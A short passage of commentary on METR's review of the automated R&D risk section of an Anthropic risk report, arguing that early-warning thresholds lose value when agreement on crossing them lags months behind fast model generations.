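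METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A warning threshold is much less useful if people can't agree until months later whether AI has passed it, especially if each generation takes only three months to build.
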